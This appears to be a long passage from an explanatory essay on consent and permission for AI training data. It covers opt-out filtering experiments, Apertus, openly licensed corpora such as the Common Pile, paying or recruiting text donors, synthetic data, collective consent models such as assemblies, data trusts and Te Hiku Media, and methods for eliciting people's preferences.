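On more specialized tests, however, the model trained without opted-out data was worse at recalling facts that appear in tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead it.

In another experiment, the team took a model trained only on pages from sites that allowed crawling and added medical sites that had opted out during the last stretch of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, this raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same addition made no consistent difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens. The performance lost by respecting opt-outs may therefore grow as models train on more data, though Fan and colleagues leave open what would happen with larger models. Ingrid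 would care more about a small drop in medical knowledge than about equal average scores.

Removing the news publishers probably did so little harm because much of the news remained in the data. The researchers found that documents sharing a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so filtering removed only about a quarter of the overlap. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other websites had republished. A developer can obey a newspaper's opt-out and still train on its articles, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would perform if all the text of everyone who objected were removed.

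Filtering also reduced the share of news and science pages and increased the share of personal blogs. Large publishers are more likely than bloggers to opt out, so respecting opt-outs makes a model depend slightly more on people who may not know they can refuse.

### Apertus

The largest test of the "nobody objected" standard is Apertus, a family of models trained in Switzerland by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as were used for Olmo 3. It applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls, as Fan and colleagues had done, and removed personal identifiers from the text.

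The team also made it harder for the models to memorize their training data. Models are normally trained to predict every token in a passage. The team used a variant of the "Goldfish" objective, which leaves out some of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions. The model still learns how such passages usually go, but it isn't trained to predict the skipped tokens and tends to get them wrong. In the team's tests, this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The method eases one worry about privacy without requiring Ingrid's permission.

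Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) and the universities released on 24 July 2026, can also interpret images and audio. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose to filter MINT-1T, a huge collection of web pages with their pictures. Excluding only sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the collection, while keeping only sites in their existing database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. The difference came from sites for which they had no robots.txt record, and they chose to keep those sites. Even the stricter rule would not have required anyone's consent, only that the team had a record to check.

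Some image collections record only the address of the server that stored each picture, not the page it came from. Xu and colleagues note that they could not apply opt-outs to these collections. In such cases, a lack of known objections means only that nobody could check for them.

### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, applied a stricter rule, gathering only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, meaning that no copyright applies. The eight terabytes of text, mostly English, come from 30 sources, including research papers, American patents and court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, computer code, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

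The team spent much of its effort checking which licences were genuine. Anyone can copy a novel onto a website and label it free to use, a practice known as licence laundering. To avoid such copies on YouTube, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material. On the wider web, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licences, which many authors use to let others share their work. They then checked the thousand largest sites individually, because the licence on a page might cover only a photograph. They left out several well-known datasets whose labels they didn't trust, but still expect some text got in by mistake.

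A licence on a whole collection can also be misleading. FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu, has an open licence, but it covers the database and not the pages in it, which remain under their writers' copyright. Apertus uses a lot of text from the FineWeb collections. Its developers describe their sources as permissively licensed, and they excluded datasets with restrictive terms, but most of the people who wrote the web pages never licensed them. Apertus therefore meets the "nobody objected" standard rather than the licence standard, which the Common Pile meets.

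To test whether the Common Pile was good enough, Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. They compared it with models of the same size, including Meta's first Llama, trained on as many tokens of unlicensed text. Comma outperformed them on more than half of the tests. It did best on academic knowledge and programming, and poorly on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile has few personal blogs and little text about hobbies and sports. Castro had predicted this kind of weakness in models trained on licensed text.

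The team trained a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens. They didn't have enough good text for this, so they went through the same mixture about twice, using some sources as many as 16 times. The model was still competitive with Llama 2 and other models trained on two trillion tokens.

Other groups have built similar collections under different rules. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, give the sizes of the main ones:

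- **Common Corpus** has about two trillion tokens in many languages.
- **KL3M** has 1.35 trillion tokens of English, almost all from government documents. Its makers reject "share-alike" licences, which require people who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms, so they can't use Wikipedia.
- **German Commons**, which Gienapp and colleagues built themselves, has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources.

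Stricter licence and quality criteria shrink these collections. When Gienapp and colleagues applied theirs to the German part of Common Corpus, 112 billion tokens became 70 billion. Much of the text they added to build German Commons is old. News and cultural texts make up 82% of the corpus, and the news comes mainly from historical newspaper archives. A model trained on it would have many examples of nineteenth-century German but very few of how people write to each other today.

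Smaller languages have even less permitted data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a collection of the same name, made up of Polish texts from before 1918, and reports its size as 3.1 billion words. The largest model trained on the collection has 349 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Comma.

### Does the licence lower the quality?

Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with models from 2023 and 2024, which had been trained on the web collections of that time. A comparison with newer collections is less flattering. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on nine collections, keeping everything else the same, including the number of tokens. After 300 billion tokens, four of them had these average scores on 11 tests:

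| Training collection | Licensing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | mixed or unspecified | 57% |
| MixtureVitae | permissive, with some "low-risk" additions | 56% |
| Comma's training mixture | open | 50% |
| Common Corpus (English part) | open | 47% |

Nezhurina and colleagues' results support their conclusion that licensing alone doesn't predict quality, but only because one unusual collection, MixtureVitae, almost matched FineWeb-Edu. MixtureVitae contains a lot of mathematics, reasoning exercises and sample instructions, many of them written by AI models. It narrowed the gap almost entirely on two tests where practice with such material helps. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%. The two more conventional open collections did worse than every carefully filtered web collection at all four model sizes the researchers tried.

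Training on openly licensed text therefore seems to make a model somewhat less capable, though a developer can recover part of the loss by choosing and mixing the text well. The main reason may be the kind of text people tend to license, rather than the licence itself. Government offices and academics often publish under open terms, while someone blogging about her allotment seldom thinks about licences.

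Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they fine-tune a model. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a model to read reports of clinical trials and state whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no clear difference. Only 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles had suitable licences. Training on these alone, rather than all of them, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The filter removed almost half of the examples, so the loss may be due to having fewer articles rather than to anything special about the restricted ones.

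The released model still answered correctly 92.7% of the time. But Li built it on Qwen3, a Chinese model whose pretraining text is unpublished. Licences permitted the fine-tuning, while the source of the model's English and most of its medical knowledge is unknown. Many "openly licensed" models are built this way, so a buyer who cares about permission has to ask about both pretraining and fine-tuning.

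### The distance from the best models

No model trained only on permitted text comes close to the models behind the leading chatbots. When Comma came out in 2025, it was well behind Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size. Later models trained on the Common Pile have not closed the gap. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents TinyComma, which does well for its size but has only 1.8 billion parameters and scores below the original Comma.

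Apertus is much larger but still trails. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 67.0% before fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 27B, less than half its size, scored 84.9%.

The difference can't all be attributed to the opt-outs. Olmo 3 was trained without regard to what authors wanted, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 71.4%, also far below Qwen3.5. Among smaller models, Apertus 1.5 scored higher than Olmo 3, 62.9% to 59.4%. Public and nonprofit projects have less money and computing power than large companies, and often less experience. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as the first Comma. Nobody has spent a leading company's budget on training a model with permitted text, so the available comparisons can't separate the effect of using only permitted text from the effect of having fewer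 resources.

People who work with Apertus think the missing data matters. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore as saying that the limits on data affect performance and general capabilities. An engineer at a Swiss AI company estimated that the first Apertus launched about two years behind the best American models. A Zurich agency tested version 1.5 and found it improved, but had not yet used it for clients.

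A model can be useful without being the best, though. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because the office handles sensitive papers in several languages. Swissinfo also reports that Apertus's community lead never meant it to compete with ChatGPT. Permitted data may be enough for some jobs, such as translating a residence permit, but not for others, such as the long programming tasks that companies now give to AI agents.

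### What an open licence leaves out

An open licence sets out who may copy a text, but it doesn't show that everyone involved agreed to AI training. Someone who answered a question on Stack Exchange in 2012 accepted a licence that allows almost any reuse, and probably pictured a person quoting the answer. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models. They call their collection a first step towards ethical training data.

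The people described in a text have even less say over how it is used. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, which are in the public domain. People whose divorces or medical negligence cases appear there did not license the text, and many had no choice about going to court. The team replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but the details of a case can identify someone without them.

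If Ingrid's forum had required members to post under an open licence, her post could have gone into the Common Pile without breaching copyright. She would have clicked "accept" in 2019 to join a patients' group. Accepting terms she could have read is better than having none, but it is very different from agreeing to let her post train a chatbot.

### Asking each person

Some collections do ask each contributor. The best-known one for speech is Mozilla's Common Voice. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences, other volunteers check the recordings, and Mozilla releases them for anyone to use, including to train speech recognition. By the end of 2024 the collection had more than 30,000 hours in over 130 languages, including some that companies had largely ignored. The volunteers know that their voices will help to train machines, but they can't know what every user will build. Volunteers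 who change their minds can have their recordings left out of future releases, but Mozilla can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

In 2025, Sony AI published FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured consented, were paid, and can withdraw their images. The collection is meant for testing whether AI systems treat groups of people differently, not for training models. This makes withdrawal much easier to honour, because a photograph used only for testing leaves no trace in a model.

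Common Voice and FHIBE both get much closer to valid consent than any web crawl, but both are tiny by the standards of pretraining. If every sentence in Common Voice were different and people read at 150 words a minute, its 30,000 hours of recordings would come to about 360 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 16,000 times as many. The Common Pile, which relies on licences instead of asking people, contains transcripts of over 470,000 hours of YouTube videos. At FHIBE's rate of about five photographs per person, collecting a billion images would need nearly 200 million people.

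Text for a language model raises the same problem. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. If each donor gave 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, a developer would need 15 million donors. Matching Olmo 3's pretraining data would take 89 million donors, more than the population of Germany. Many people have written 50,000 words in emails and messages, but much of that is routine messages like "running late", and the rest often includes secrets other people told them.

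A developer could use fewer donors by training on each text more than once. The Comma team planned for up to six passes over a source in a run of one trillion tokens. If every text were used six times, 2.5 million donors would be enough. That is about five times as many people as joined UK Biobank, so recruiting them is conceivable, but a biobank asks for blood samples in a clinic, not private correspondence. Repeating text also brings diminishing returns and, as the experiments with made-up biographies showed, makes memorization more likely, which would put the donors' privacy at greater risk.

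Personal agreement is much more practical for fine-tuning and testing, which need less data. Li's model learned its task from fewer than 1,500 articles. A patients' organisation could collect that many conversations from volunteers, on terms narrow enough for Ingrid to give informed consent. The organisation would still have to start from a model pretrained on other people's writing.

### What it would cost to pay

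If people won't donate enough text, a developer could buy it. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote a model's pretraining text would cost billions of dollars, even at very low wages.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Someone who types 40 words a minute would need 19 billion minutes, or about 310 million hours, to produce one trillion tokens. At five dollars an hour, the typing would cost $1.6 billion. Text on the scale of Olmo 3's pretraining would cost more than $9 billion. These figures exclude the work that comes before the typing, such as the year a scientist may spend on the research behind a 5,000-word paper.

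But Ingrid wrote her post years ago for her own reasons, and she might let a company train on it for far less than it would cost to pay someone to write it. If 15 million people each took $50 for 50,000 words, a trillion tokens would cost $750 million, plus the expense of finding the sellers and checking that they wrote what they sold. Nobody knows how many people would sell at this price, and the offer would appeal most to those who need the money.

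Large companies could afford such sums but university projects couldn't, so a rule that every author must be paid might leave the field to the companies that have taken the most data without paying. Solove and Hartzog feared that a ban on scraping would have a similar effect. Public funding could reduce this risk if the resulting collection were open to everyone, but taxpayers would then be paying for text that commercial developers would use for free.

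### Can synthetic data replace people's text?

A developer without enough permitted text can have an AI model write more. MixtureVitae's good results suggest that this works, at least on exam-style tests.

Text written by a model trained on scraped pages depends on people who never gave permission, however the developer labels it. Kandpal and colleagues left model-written text out of the Common Pile for this reason. They note that nobody has established whether a developer may put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed work.

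The label on an adapted dataset can also omit the original's restrictions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model for Tamil, describes a dataset called Tamil Alpaca that the project had used in training. It is a translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford University researchers made with an AI model and released for non-commercial use only. The Tamil version is labelled GPL-3.0, a licence that permits commercial use, so a developer who read only that label would not know about the original restriction.

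The Agaram team let the leading commercial models write the users' side of its synthetic training conversations, but allowed only models with downloadable weights to write the assistant's replies. A rule like this can keep a developer within a commercial provider's terms of service, but it does nothing for the people whose writing trained the downloadable models, because the makers of those models often don't disclose what they used. Even Apertus relies on such a model. In the last stage of its training, the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 learned from a Qwen model's criticism of its answers.

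Someone who thinks the developer needed permission to train a model on public posts has no reason to think that training a second model on the first one's output removes the need. Those who compare training to human reading could reply that if training on the posts wrongs nobody, neither does using what the model writes, but this is a defence of the original scraping.

Some synthetic data avoids the objection. A program can generate millions of arithmetic problems and check the answers without copying anyone's writing. A developer could also use a model trained only on permitted text, such as Comma, to write training material for its successor. The successor's training data would be as well permitted as Comma's, but Comma learned from patents and court decisions and can't explain everyday life much better than they do. It could produce any amount of advice on telling an employer about epilepsy,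 but the advice would reflect less knowledge of the subject than Ingrid had in 2019.

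## Can a community consent or refuse as a group?

If the members of Ingrid's forum voted on whether to admit AI developers, and on what terms, she would have some say over far more text than her own post.

### The argument for deciding together

Individual consent covers a person's dealings with whoever collects her data. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) argues that this does not address the usual reason for collecting data, which is to learn how people resemble one another. In one of her examples, a former gang member called Adam posts a photo of his tattoo on a site for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels it as a gang tattoo because he hopes to help identify other members. A company buys the site and uses its photos to build a recognition tool for the police, who then detain Ben because he has the same tattoo.

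Adam agreed to share his photo and approves of the result. Ben shared nothing, so he had no chance to refuse. Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company vertical and his relation to Ben horizontal. Data law mostly governs vertical relations, so stronger consent rights for Adam wouldn't help Ben.

In her other main example, a company records every household's water use and sells what it learns to advertisers and insurers. In a second version, a public authority collects the same data to share out water fairly during droughts. A resident called Cate objects to the authority's plan, but her refusal would achieve little because the authority can learn about households like hers from her neighbours' data. If many people refused, the plan would become less accurate, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that the authority could legitimately make collection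 compulsory if residents had a real say in its purposes and conditions, while the company's collection would lack that legitimacy even if every resident agreed to it.

Zong (2020), in *From Individual Consent to Collective Refusal*, argues, more practically, that one person's refusal doesn't change what a company does. In January 2019 IBM released about a million photos of people from the photo site Flickr to improve facial recognition. It offered the people in them a chance to opt out, but removing one face from a million would have changed almost nothing. Some of them sued as a group instead, while campaigners pressed for bans and technology workers protested to their employers. In June 2020 IBM announced it would stop offering and developing facial recognition. Zong's account doesn't establish which of these pressures mattered, and IBM made its announcement during the protests over the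 police killing of George Floyd.

Viljoen's argument applies best to systems that sort people, such as the tattoo tool, and is weak when a model only learns grammar from Ingrid's post. If a company used the forum to train a model that spots epilepsy in people's writing, people with epilepsy who never joined would have a stake in the decision. They need a say over how companies use the model, which a group could get by attaching conditions to its permission.

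### A consent assembly, step by step

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen people decide for a larger group, but nobody has held one yet. Their paper presents a design and two fictional cases, which an outside expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed.

In one case about generative AI, a start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several platforms years ago. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they couldn't have known that AI models would learn to generate images from their photos. Some have since deleted their accounts, and many photos show people who never had one. The platforms aren't sure that the old consent covers training, so they ask for an assembly, which the national data protection authority organizes.

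The authority begins by choosing the members. Organizers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. Those who volunteer enter a lottery, which picks between 30 and 200 members who together resemble the population in age, gender and other traits. Anyone with a professional interest in the outcome is ineligible. In the photo example, the authority includes both people who uploaded photos and people who didn't. It also runs a second assembly for women and people from racial minorities, because AI systems have often harmed these groups.

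The members then hear from the start-up, the platforms, and independent lawyers and engineers. They can ask what the model will be able to produce and what would prevent misuse. They then deliberate with a neutral facilitator, partly in small groups so that quieter members speak. Ideally they can also negotiate terms with the companies.

An assembly can accept the request, reject it, or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long companies may keep the data. Kyi and colleagues suggest issuing only recommendations that at least 75% of the assembly's members support. In the fictional case, the members reject the request, mainly because the users' original consent didn't account for generative AI. The start-up can submit a revised proposal to an assembly with new members. A new assembly should also meet whenever the technology or the law changes.

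The refusal is part of a story, so it isn't evidence of how real people would vote. Real citizens' assemblies tend to agree. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which 90% of proposed policies won the support of more than 70% of members. But members usually help to write the proposals, and a company's request might be more divisive. The design doesn't specify what happens if 60% vote yes. The natural answer is that the company may not go ahead, because a group that can't agree has not consented.

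The best argument for an assembly is that its members have time to understand the question. An assembly of 100 people meeting for 20 eight-hour days would spend 16,000 hours on it. A platform's 100 million users would spend more than 16 million hours if each read a consent notice for ten minutes, and they would understand much less. Kyi and colleagues also propose holding one assembly for each purpose, such as training image generators, instead of one for each company.

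### Trusts and cooperatives

Some groups already manage data together. In a data trust, people pool their data, or their rights over it, under trustees who must act in their interest and who negotiate with anyone who wants to use the data. In a data cooperative, the members run the organization themselves. Viljoen mentions Abalobi, a South African platform that shows fishing communities where their catch is sold. Fishing cooperatives manage the platform and decide together how it works.

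Ingrid could benefit from either arrangement. A developer has no reason to bargain over one post worth a few cents, but it might bargain with trustees who controlled the archives of 500 patient forums. The trustees could demand payment, forbid uses such as insurance scoring, and hire an auditor to check that the developer complies.

The smartphone experiment in which people gave up privacy for money also suggests that a group can give away less if its members coordinate. Pournaras and colleagues used software to choose among each person's recorded patterns of sharing so that the group supplied roughly what a service needed. On average, this restored 77% of the privacy that people had given up for payment, and it cost the data collectors 10.7% less than paying people individually. However, the software made its choices only after the patterns had been recorded. The data also came from phone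 sensors, and the service needed a limited amount of it, whereas a developer that wants as much text as possible has no comparable limit.

Viljoen's main criticism of private trusts is that they usually represent only the people who supply data, so Adam could join one but Ben couldn't. She also describes a trust proposed by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a neighbourhood full of sensors that it planned in Toronto. The company offered this "civic data trust" after residents protested. The proposal combined permission to collect data with permission to use it, and gave the company more control over the most sensitive information. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the neighbourhood project in 2020.

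### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Indigenous peoples have done the most to put group control of data into practice. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset that anyone can download may be FAIR even if the people it came from gain nothing and have no say. BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course text, includes a related set of Māori principles. Under these, consent should be free, prior and informed, and where it is less well defined, stronger governance should make up for it.

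Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to AI. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, and has broadcast in Māori since the early 1990s. According to the station's own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders met in 2013 and confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the region's language. It then digitized thousands of hours of recordings, many of them of native speakers. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so the station decided to build speech recognition software.

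The software needed many more examples of speech with matching text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the staff explained the project to elders, won their support and recorded them first. They then invited everyone else. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. Common Voice had about 100 times as many hours in total, so a community can build a useful tool with a modest amount of data if the task is narrow.

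The people who read phrases knew what the phrases were for. Most speakers in the older recordings had agreed to be on the radio, and some have since died. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the station used decades of these archived recordings to develop the software. Nobody could ask all the speakers, so the project relied on the elders' support and the station's promise to look after the recordings. The Māori principles call for stronger governance in cases like this.

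Te Hiku set out its promise in a licence named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship. Under the licence, the station looks after the data but doesn't own it, handles requests according to Māori custom, and returns any benefit to the communities the data came from. One such benefit is software that corrects learners' pronunciation as they read aloud, which *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Keoni Mahelona, 2022) presents as one of the project's applications.

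Outsiders can use some of the tools only if they sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori language (Tahu Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that large technology companies tried to buy rights to the data. The station refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, recalled that an earlier generation had been beaten for speaking Māori, and objected that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". The station also won't release the data openly, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data, so others would gain more. The drawback is that a researcher with a good idea has to ask permission and may not get it.

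### Voting on the mixture

A group could also decide what goes into a dataset instead of only answering yes or no. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to do this based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It assumes that people have no opinion on individual documents but may care about the overall composition. The organizers would therefore divide the data into types, such as news, journals and forum posts, and ask each person what share of the dataset each type should make up. A voting rule would combine the answers into a single mixture. People could also name types to leave out.

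A group's decision can depend on the rule used to combine its members' answers. Suppose three people are planning a training set for a medical chatbot. Ingrid wants 0% of it to come from patient forums, Omar wants 40% and Petra wants 50%. The mean of their answers is 30%, while the median, or middle answer, is 40%.

Now suppose Petra exaggerates and claims to want 100%. The mean rises to about 47%, close to the 50% she really wants, but the median stays at 40%. Petra could move the median only by naming a figure below 40%, which would take the result further from what she wants. Ingrid can't lower it either, because she has already given the lowest possible answer. For this reason, Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians when a group has to choose a single number, such as the maximum error rate it will tolerate.

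Choosing a whole mixture is harder. If Ingrid wanted only journals, Omar only forums and Petra only news, the median for each source would be 0%, and the dataset would be empty. In less extreme cases, the medians may add up to 90% or 120%. Organizers could scale them to 100%, but scaling can give people a reason to exaggerate again. They would need a rule designed for dividing up a whole. Bachmann and colleagues cite research on such rules but don't choose one.

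The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Ingrid may want 0% because the forums contain her medical history, while Omar chose 40% as a rough guess, but the result is still 40%. Letting people exclude a type of data would protect her better, though if one person could do this alone, the group might soon have no data left. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that people without technical training can say what share of a dataset should be news.

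### Members who disagree

Suppose 80% of the forum's members vote to allow training and Ingrid votes against it. It seems wrong to call the result her consent. Kyi and colleagues compare collective consent to elections and trade unions, where a decision also binds the people who voted against it. But democracies usually protect some things from majority votes, and a person's medical history is a good candidate for that protection. Kyi and colleagues accept this and would let individuals opt out.

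In Viljoen's water example, letting households opt out would cause problems because the authority needs data from most of them. A developer doing pretraining doesn't need any particular person's posts, so it has little reason to deny Ingrid an opt-out. But she would still depend on the group to negotiate limits on how the developer uses what its model learns from the other members.

A vote to refuse imposes less on the minority than a vote to allow access. If the forum's members vote no and Omar wants to contribute, he can still donate his own posts directly to a developer, as long as he leaves out other people's replies. It therefore seems reasonable to let a majority refuse access to the shared archive, but to apply a majority's permission only to members who haven't objected.

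### Who belongs, and who speaks for them?

The forum's vote could include its current members, everyone who ever posted, or everyone with epilepsy. Current members are easiest to reach, but they may be a small fraction of the people who wrote the archive. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, but leave open how to identify them and how much weight to give each. They think people should settle these questions democratically too, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part in that earlier vote.

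A random sample needs no spokesperson but can miss small groups. About one person in 100 has epilepsy, so an assembly of 100 drawn from the whole population would probably include one such person or none. Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns and apply each assembly's decision to the people it represents. This could work for privacy settings but is harder to apply to a photo that shows people from several groups.

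Te Hiku had an advantage here because the five iwi already had elders, trustees and customs for making decisions, but 84% of their members live outside the region. Much of the work on Māori data rights also deals with iwi, although smaller kinship groups called hapū connect people most directly to their land. Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property, and that some of the licences contradict Māori sovereignty. Taiuru proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original.

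Group control can be legitimate despite these disagreements, just as elections can be legitimate despite disputes over electoral boundaries. But the disagreements do suggest that the people closest to the data should make the decision. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has taken this approach with a Māori voice model. Instead of releasing it publicly, he is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians, because he thinks his university should not have that role.

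### Capture by organized interests

A company that wants data has more money than a panel of volunteers and can wait longer. Kyi and colleagues propose that a regulator or an independent charity run the assembly, and they cite research in which members of citizens' assemblies saw through attempts to manipulate them. Those assemblies mostly dealt with public policy, whereas a company seeking training data may be the only party that knows how its model works. Independent engineers would therefore need to have access to the model and take part in the briefing.

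Another weakness is that a company can keep asking until an assembly agrees. Suppose it revises its proposal slightly after each refusal and presents it to a new set of members. If each assembly has a 10% chance of approving the proposal, the chance of at least one approval within seven attempts is more than 50%. A rule that a refusal stands for several years unless the proposal changes substantially would remove most of this advantage.

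Votes on a dataset's composition have a similar problem. Taking the median vote protects the group from one person who exaggerates their preference, but not from a company that recruits more than half the voters.

### Laws built around individuals

European data protection law treats consent as a decision by each person. Kyi and colleagues concede that an assembly's decision may not be specific enough to count as consent under the GDPR. They suggest that assemblies could instead set defaults that individuals may change, or their decisions could form part of an industry code of conduct. Legislators could also add a new legal ground for using data. People may not even be free to transfer their data rights to a group. Viljoen reported that, while the EU was drafting its Data Governance Act, many commentators believed that allowing this would violate fundamental rights.

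A group's refusal fits existing law better than its permission. If the forum's members vote to keep developers out, the owner can carry out their decision through robots.txt, which the EDPB tells developers to respect. But a vote to let developers in can't replace Ingrid's explicit consent to the use of her health data.

Some legal systems focus less on individuals. Luminate's *A new balance for data protection* includes a response by Brazilian researchers, who point out that their country's law already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in areas such as consumer protection and the environment. They see the remaining task as connecting those protections with data law.

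New Zealand's Privacy Act recognizes no collective right to privacy, and the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku's licence can bind those who sign it, but not a company that trains on Māori speech it finds elsewhere online. Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. Some are now building their own infrastructure. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a new network, independent of government, on which Māori organizations can store their data.

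## How can people be asked what they want from an AI?

A developer who has permission to use people's text still has to decide how the finished model should behave. Suppose a company is building a chatbot for people with epilepsy and wants to know how the chatbot should reply when someone asks whether to worry about a new drug. The company could consult Ingrid in at least six ways, each producing a different kind of answer.

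| Method | What Ingrid does | What the company keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers | Picks the better of two replies | One choice per pair | Her reasons |
| Rating rules | Scores written rules, such as "Never suggest a change of dose" | One score per rule | Exceptions, and anything the rules leave out |
| Proposing and voting | Writes a statement and votes on other people's | Statements and votes | What each voter took a statement to mean |
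| Interview by a model | Answers questions that depend on her earlier answers | A transcript | Topics the model didn't raise |
| Describing a hard case | Explains what she would pay attention to in one difficult situation | A list of considerations | How far they apply elsewhere |
| Deliberation | Hears evidence and argues with others before deciding | A group's recommendations | What she thought beforehand, and often the minority's view |

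Ranking takes seconds and Ingrid doesn't have to put anything into words. But if she picks the reply that tells her to ring her neurologist, the company can't tell whether she liked the advice, the tone or the shorter sentences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that raters may not even be answering the same question. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one way of training a model on such judgements.)

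Anyone can read a written rule, but many rules are too vague to apply. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists statements that emerged as shared values from one public vote on rules for an AI, including that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Neither statement would help a developer choose between two replies about a drug.

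Bachmann and colleagues expect that broad public input will usually need some deliberation, because most of the people an AI system affects are not experts. But a consent assembly, for example, would take days of many people's time. A language model can interview thousands of people separately for very little money, and much recent research is about how much a company can learn that way.

### Letting the model choose the questions

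Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They treat asking as a trade-off. Let f stand for the judgements a person would actually make, s for what she tells the system, and f̂(s) for the judgements the system predicts from that. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible, on average over all users:

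a · C(s) + b · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the effort the person spends, A is how far the predictions differ from the person's real judgements, and a and b set how much each matters. If Ingrid says nothing, C is zero but the system has to guess. If she writes ten pages, the guesses improve but the writing takes up her evening. A good question reduces the errors a lot and takes her little effort to answer.

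The researchers gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and told it to write the question whose answer would reveal the most, instead of minimising this sum directly. GPT-4 wrote what looked like an informative question without calculating its own uncertainty. The question could be an invented case for the person to judge, a yes-or-no question or an open one.

They tested this on 388 people and three tasks: predicting which online articles someone would want to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes. Others spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing or, in the article task only, labelling real articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 used what each person had said earlier to estimate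 the probability that they would answer yes to each case. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if they answered no.

Five minutes of questions improved the predictions in all three tasks, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with invented cases. Questions did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewards speed. They also did better than labelling in the article task. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

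People also described their own preferences badly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People who had described their reading tastes rated how well their descriptions covered those tastes at an average of 5.3 on a scale from one to seven, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

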